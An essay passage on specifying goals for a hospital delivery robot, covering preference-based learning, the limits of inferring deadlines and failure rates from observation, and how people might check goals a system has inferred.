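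People can often recognise good behaviour that they couldn't define. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated robot to do backflips by repeatedly asking a person which of two short video clips looked more like a backflip. This took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of the person's time. Writing a formula or a reward for a backflip would have been much harder. Comparing clips also avoids the errors that Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues found, because the person doesn't have to interpret operators such as "until".

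However, observing behaviour doesn't settle most of the manager's choices about time and success. Suppose the robot watches the hospital's porters for a year, and they deliver every parcel within 12 minutes. These observations fit a deadline of 12 minutes or an hour, an unnamed limit, and no limit at all. They don't even show that 12 minutes is good enough, because the porters may be slower than the wards would like. A complaint about a parcel that took 20 minutes narrows the range, but only once a parcel has been that late. Clips of a second or two, like those in the backflip experiment, can't show a late delivery.

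The acceptable failure rate is just as hard to observe. If porters lose one parcel in 200, the robot can't tell whether the hospital tolerates this or has failed to prevent it. A year in which the lift always worked also doesn't show what the robot should do when the lift breaks down, how long it should keep trying, or whether it may force the door. The robot has to fill these gaps with assumptions, which its designer supplies, perhaps without noticing, by choosing how long the training runs last and how much a delayed reward counts.

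A hospital that uses inferred goals may also want to check them. Researchers have built systems that learn temporal-logic formulas from demonstrations, partly so that people can inspect what the system has learned. Siu and colleagues tested whether people can do this, and their participants would have done slightly better by approving everything. It seems better to show the manager runs on which the inferred goal and its closest alternatives differ. The manager can then settle the deadline case by case, but still has to decide separately how many failures to accept and what the robot should do when it can't deliver.
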